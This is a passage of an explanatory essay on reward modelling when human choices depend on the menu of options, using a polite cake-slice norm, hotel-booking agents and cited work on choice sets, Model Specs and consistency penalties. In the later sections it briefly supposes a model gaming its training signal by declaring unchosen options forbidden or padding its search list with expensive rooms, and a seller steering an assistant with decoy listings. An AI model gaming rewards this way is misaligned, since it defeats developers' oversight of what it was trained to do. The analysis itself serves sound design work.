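A reward model can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging.

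Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that learned what a person wanted by watching them cross a grid containing lava. Each robot assumed the person had chosen the best or nearly the best route from a menu. The researchers varied how this menu differed from the real one and measured how much worse the robot did than one that knew the real menu. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

In one condition, the robot's menu included everything the person had considered, plus a better route that the person had not considered, and the average loss was 0.23 points. In another, the person had also considered routes missing from the robot's menu. The average loss rose to 2.06 points, and the largest was 24.7. In the worst cases, the person's route was the worst on the robot's menu, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

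A norm can cause the same mistake. When the guest takes s from {s, m}, the permissible set contains only s. A robot that assumes the guest could also have taken m will infer that the guest likes small slices. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a larger menu when in doubt, because wrongly including extra options tends to be harmless, or even helpful, when the person's real menu included the best option. This would be bad advice for learning from the guest, who regularly leaves the best option for someone else.

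### Similar options

Later work on IIA in reward models has mostly concerned options that resemble each other. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which someone who likes one option may be more likely to like another. Suppose people split evenly between any two of three hotels. When all three are available, one hotel should get about half of the bookings if the other two are almost identical, but a third if all three are unrelated. Choices between pairs cannot distinguish these cases, but they prove that choices from three options at a time can, however many options there are in total.

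This model still can't represent the guest. It assumes that each person takes the option they value most, so adding an option never makes an existing one more popular. The same is true of the Luce Alignment Model.

Similarity also seems to have a much smaller effect than a norm. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were more one-sided than Bradley-Terry scores implied. A version predicted to win 70% of the time would typically win 76%.

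Because Arena shows only two answers, Bakshi and colleagues also had four language models choose among three. When the third answer came from a close relative of model A instead of an unrelated model, the odds of choosing model B's answer over model A's rose by about 10%. Within single prompts, the average increase was only about 3%, which could have been chance. They caution that their results may not carry over to reward models, which score an answer to a given prompt rather than a model's answers in general.

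### Scores that depend on the whole menu

One remedy is to let an option's score change with the menu. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from McFadden's universal logit, which replaces r(x) with a score u(x, S) for option x on menu S. The paper then breaks this score into a base value plus adjustments for each other option on the menu, each pair of other options, and so on.

With three slices, the guest's norm needs only one adjustment. The base values can be 0 for s, −5 for m and −10 for l, with 10 added to the score of m whenever l is present.

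| Plate | Score of s | Score of m | Score of l | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {s, m} | 0 | −5 | not available | s |
| {s, l} | 0 | not available | −10 | s |
| {m, l} | not available | 5 | −10 | m |
| {s, m, l} | 0 | 5 | −10 | m |

The number of possible adjustments grows quickly, from 12 terms for three options to 5,120 for ten, counting the base values. Zhang and colleagues use a neural network that reads features of each option, such as its size, and lets the developer limit how many options can interact. The features let the network generalize to new slices, but it might learn to avoid slices over 200 grams instead of avoiding the largest slice on each plate. Testing it on plates with only very small slices and plates with only very large ones would show which rule it had learned.

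A more serious difficulty is that the universal logit can fit any pattern of choice, including people's mistakes. DeepHalo represents a decoy as an option that raises another option's score, as l does to m in the table. A reward model trained on shoppers' choices could therefore learn their manners and their susceptibility to decoys in the same way, without distinguishing the manners, which are worth keeping, from the susceptibility, which is an error.

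Some reward models for chatbots already consider several answers together. *RMGAP* (2026) describes one that shuffles four answers to reduce the effect of position, ranks them, and gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) converts ranks into rewards that run from 1 for the best answer to −1 for the worst. An answer's reward then depends on the others in its group, but that group is whatever the language model wrote during training, not the menu that the right answer depends on.

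Applying the guest's norm to the group of answers being compared, instead of the plate described in the prompt, could undo the training. Suppose a judge compares groups of eight answers and puts the second largest slice first. Early on, most groups include l, so the judge usually puts m first. But once the model has learned to take l only 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups lack it. In those groups m is the largest slice, so the judge puts s first. To prevent this, the judge has to apply the norm to the plate, even when no answer in the group takes l.

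### Labels for larger plates

A reward model that can represent the norm still needs labels to learn it. A network that had learned to compare sizes would presumably need labels for only a fraction of the possible plates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends shuffling the options, because people tend to prefer whatever they see first, and having people rank only the top few, because full rankings are expensive to collect.

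When labelers judge whether a choice follows a norm, their answers depend on how they understand the question. Labelers asked which slice is best may choose the one they would like to eat, but if they are asked which slice a polite guest should take, they will consider the other slices on the plate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether rewording a question could make people's answers fit the formula that a developer had assumed. The new wording improved the learned rewards for one formula but not consistently for another. A developer could use the same technique to get labels that fit Bradley-Terry, by asking people to judge each slice as if it were alone, but this would remove the norm from the data.

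Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that observed choices are a poor basis for training in any case. Many biases in such data, such as a tendency to pick the first item on a list, do not shrink as the data set grows. They think people are better at stating principles than at acting on them, and would train models on stated principles where possible. This would help to distinguish manners from decoy effects, since people might endorse a rule against taking the largest slice but would be unlikely to endorse a rule to spend more when a bad laptop is on the shelf. But a developer who took alpha and gamma as the principles would rule out the guest's manners from the start.

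### Removing forbidden options first

A system with a written rule can follow the two steps that Sen and Xu used to describe norms. It first removes the options the rule forbids, then chooses the permitted option with the highest reward.

The reward model has to use the rule as well. Suppose the developer trains it on pairs in the ordinary way, so that s scores higher than m, and adds the filter afterwards. On the full plate, the filter removes l, and the system then takes s, which is still wrong if the guest wants as much cake as manners allow. The remedy is to change the formula used in training so that the probability of choosing x from S is

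e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over the permissible options in S)

When labelers take s from {s, m}, s is the only permissible option, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever the scores are, and the reward model learns nothing. When they take m from the full plate, the reward model learns to score m above s. These are the inferences Bossert and Suzumura's theory allows. The formula also corrects the robot's mistake about the menu, because it compares each choice only with what the guest could have taken without breaking the rule.

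A filter requires an exact rule and a complete list of options. The developer must decide in advance what happens when two slices tie for largest or only one is left. A strict filter also leaves a guest with 20 grams of cake when the other slice weighs 200. And it is unclear how to apply a filter when nobody has listed the options, as when an agent plans a trip or writes a program.

Rules written for familiar cases may not cover new ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that one of the main problems with the instructions Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 was that the models struggled to apply them to new situations.

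### Reasoning about a written norm

Anthropic's newer document relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends Claude to have, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in it that the document plays a crucial role in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles but kept some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons.

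A hard constraint of this kind works as a filter, but it doesn't depend on the menu. As long as the model can always refuse, a fixed ranking that puts help with bioweapons last will produce the same choices, just as a ranking that puts nuts last would for someone who never eats them. Ordinary reward models can represent such bans. They are insufficient only for rules that refer to the other options, like the one about the largest slice.

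OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), directs its models in the October 27, 2025 version to follow a "chain of command", under which they obey users and developers except in specific categories of cases that call for a refusal or a safer answer. Whether a model should follow an instruction can therefore depend on who gave it and what else they have asked for. The right answer can change with this context even when the menu stays the same.

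A model that reasons about the purpose of the guest's norm could handle cases that a filter gets wrong. It could take the 200-gram slice when everyone else has finished eating, or notice that the large slice is only for display. But its choices are harder to predict than a filter's, and a trader could try to persuade it that a new plate is a new dinner. An observer can't tell whether a surprising choice was a sensible exception or a failure to follow the norm unless the model's reasons are available and accurate.

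Developers can combine these approaches by using the written norm to produce labels. Azar reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic data and rank responses during training. For the guest's norm, a program could generate thousands of plates, and a judge model given the rule could rank the answers for each one. This would be much cheaper than hiring people, but a judge model that misapplied the rule would repeat the mistake on every plate.

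The finished model also needs testing. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. A test of a positional norm would have to change one slice at a time and keep the wording constant, since a model might state the rule correctly and still take the wrong slice.

### Training for consistency without labels

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using representation theorems as another source of training signals, one that requires no labels. These theorems state that choices meet certain conditions if and only if some objective explains them. One example is the result that alpha and gamma hold exactly when one relation explains every choice.

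The developer generates artificial choice problems, gives them to the model and calculates a penalty from its answers. The developer can use the penalty as a test score or train the model to reduce it. Andrews considers three versions.

| The model's task | What should explain its answers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Give probabilities for related events | One probability distribution | The largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked against it |
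| Divide a budget among goods at different prices | One utility function | 1 − e |
| Divide a budget among assets that pay off in different circumstances | One set of beliefs and one utility function | A similar measure based on the payoffs |

In the second row, e measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. The assistant that spends $8 a week on whichever fruit is more expensive has an e of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, because each week it could have bought the other week's fruit for half the money.

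Because the conditions are necessary and sufficient, a model whose answers fully satisfy them has passed every test of that standard of rationality that can be run on those answers. This is an advantage over testing only some conditions, such as transitivity. But Andrews emphasizes that coherence is not enough, because a perfectly consistent model could have terrible aims. The choice of conditions also matters, because the strictest version rules out caution about unknown odds, which some people would want in a model facing real uncertainty.

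These penalties work well for removing errors caused by how a problem is worded. Andrews would describe each problem in several ways and count any contradictions in the answers. A norm like the guest's would not justify such contradictions.

It is less clear what a penalty should do when a model's answers combine several rankings, each consistent on its own. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of such rankings fits the cycles in language models' choices better than a single ranking with random noise does. Suppose a model ranks hotels by price in some answers and by comfort in others. A penalty could push it toward one ranking for everyone, though some users may want the other. Andrews's advice to fix a role for each batch of questions would help if the rankings belonged to different roles. If they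 alternate at random within one role, the developer has to decide which to keep.

### A penalty that leaves the norm alone

Andrews's penalties apply to bets and budgets, but a similar penalty for cake could be the smallest number of choices that would have to change for a single ranking to explain all of them. The guest's choices from the four plates would need only one change. The guest could take s from the full plate, which would turn them into someone who prefers small slices, or take m from {s, m}, which would break the norm. Either way, a model trained to remove the penalty would lose the norm.

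The alternative is to calculate the penalty after removing the options that the norm forbids. The table applies both versions to four guests, each offered three plates. "xl" means an extra-large slice.

| Guest | From {s, m} | From {s, m, l} | From {s, m, xl} | Ordinary penalty | Penalty within permissible sets | Forbidden slices taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | s | m | m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
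| Wavering | s | m | s | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fond of small slices | s | s | s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | m | l | xl | 0 | does not apply | 3 |

The ordinary penalty is the same for the polite guest and the wavering guest, and lower for the greedy guest. When the penalty is applied only within permissible sets, the polite guest receives none. The wavering guest still receives one, because no preference explains their choices from the two larger plates, even allowing for the norm. The greedy guest never chooses from the permissible set, so the developer needs a separate penalty for breaking the rule.

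This version fits Andrews's approach because Bossert and Suzumura's theorems are also representation theorems. The developer should use at least the second, which rules out cyclic preferences.

However, the developer now has to supply the norm, because a model that could propose its own could reduce the penalty to zero by forbidding everything it didn't choose. The developer should write the norm before training and have a separate program work out the permissible sets. Even a norm written this way weakens the test if it forbids many options, because a permissible set with only one option can't reveal an inconsistency. The guest's norm always permits just one item on a plate of two, so the training problems have to include larger plates.

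### Settings for an agent

When an agent acts over several steps, its developers also have to decide what counts as its menu. Suppose an assistant that never books the most expensive room finds rooms at $200, $300 and $900, and the $900 room sells out while the assistant is comparing reviews. If the menu is whatever is available now, the assistant can only book the $200 room. If the menu includes everything offered since the user made the request, the assistant can still book the $300 room.

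The longer menu protects the assistant from pumps like Case 3, in which the guest pays for a slice that will soon be free. But the assistant can use that menu only if its input, both in training and in use, includes the highest price seen so far. A model trained on separate lists would probably apply the norm to each list separately. It makes sense to start the menu at the user's request, because a hotel can't easily claim that a new request has begun.

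The developer must also decide who can add to the menu, so that a hotel can't steer the assistant by listing a $900 suite that nobody wants. The assistant could count only rooms that are available to book and meet the user's requirements. If the user's limit were $400 a night, the suite wouldn't affect the choice. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes OpenAI's chain of command as having five levels. A developer could rank changes to the menu similarly, letting users add or exclude rooms while the assistant treats a seller's listings as claims to check.

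The assistant should have no reason to change the menu, but it would have one if it earned a higher reward for choosing from a longer list, padded with expensive rooms it would never book. GRPO, a common training method, partly avoids this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that GRPO takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, so an answer gains nothing from a prompt on which every answer scores well. But if the developer scores whole bookings, including the search, an attempt that creates a longer list will score above the average of the other attempts. The developer would then have to reward each choice relative to the menu it came from, or penalize searches that only lengthen the list.

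Finally, someone has to decide how much the user may lose because of the norm. If the only rooms are a dormitory bed at $60 and a private room at $180, a strict filter puts the user in the dormitory. The developer could instead treat breaking the norm as equivalent to losing $50, so that the assistant books the private room if the user would be more than $50 better off there, after allowing for the price. This also limits how much a trader can charge the assistant for avoiding a violation.

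The right limit depends on whom the norm protects. The user should be able to waive a rule against booking the most expensive room, because it protects their own budget. A rule against taking the last wheelchair-accessible room, unless the traveler needs it, protects someone else, so the user's convenience is a weaker reason to set it aside. Either way, the user may end up with a worse room. OpenAI lists giving users the information they need to make their own decisions as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. Here, that information would include the room that the norm ruled out and its price.
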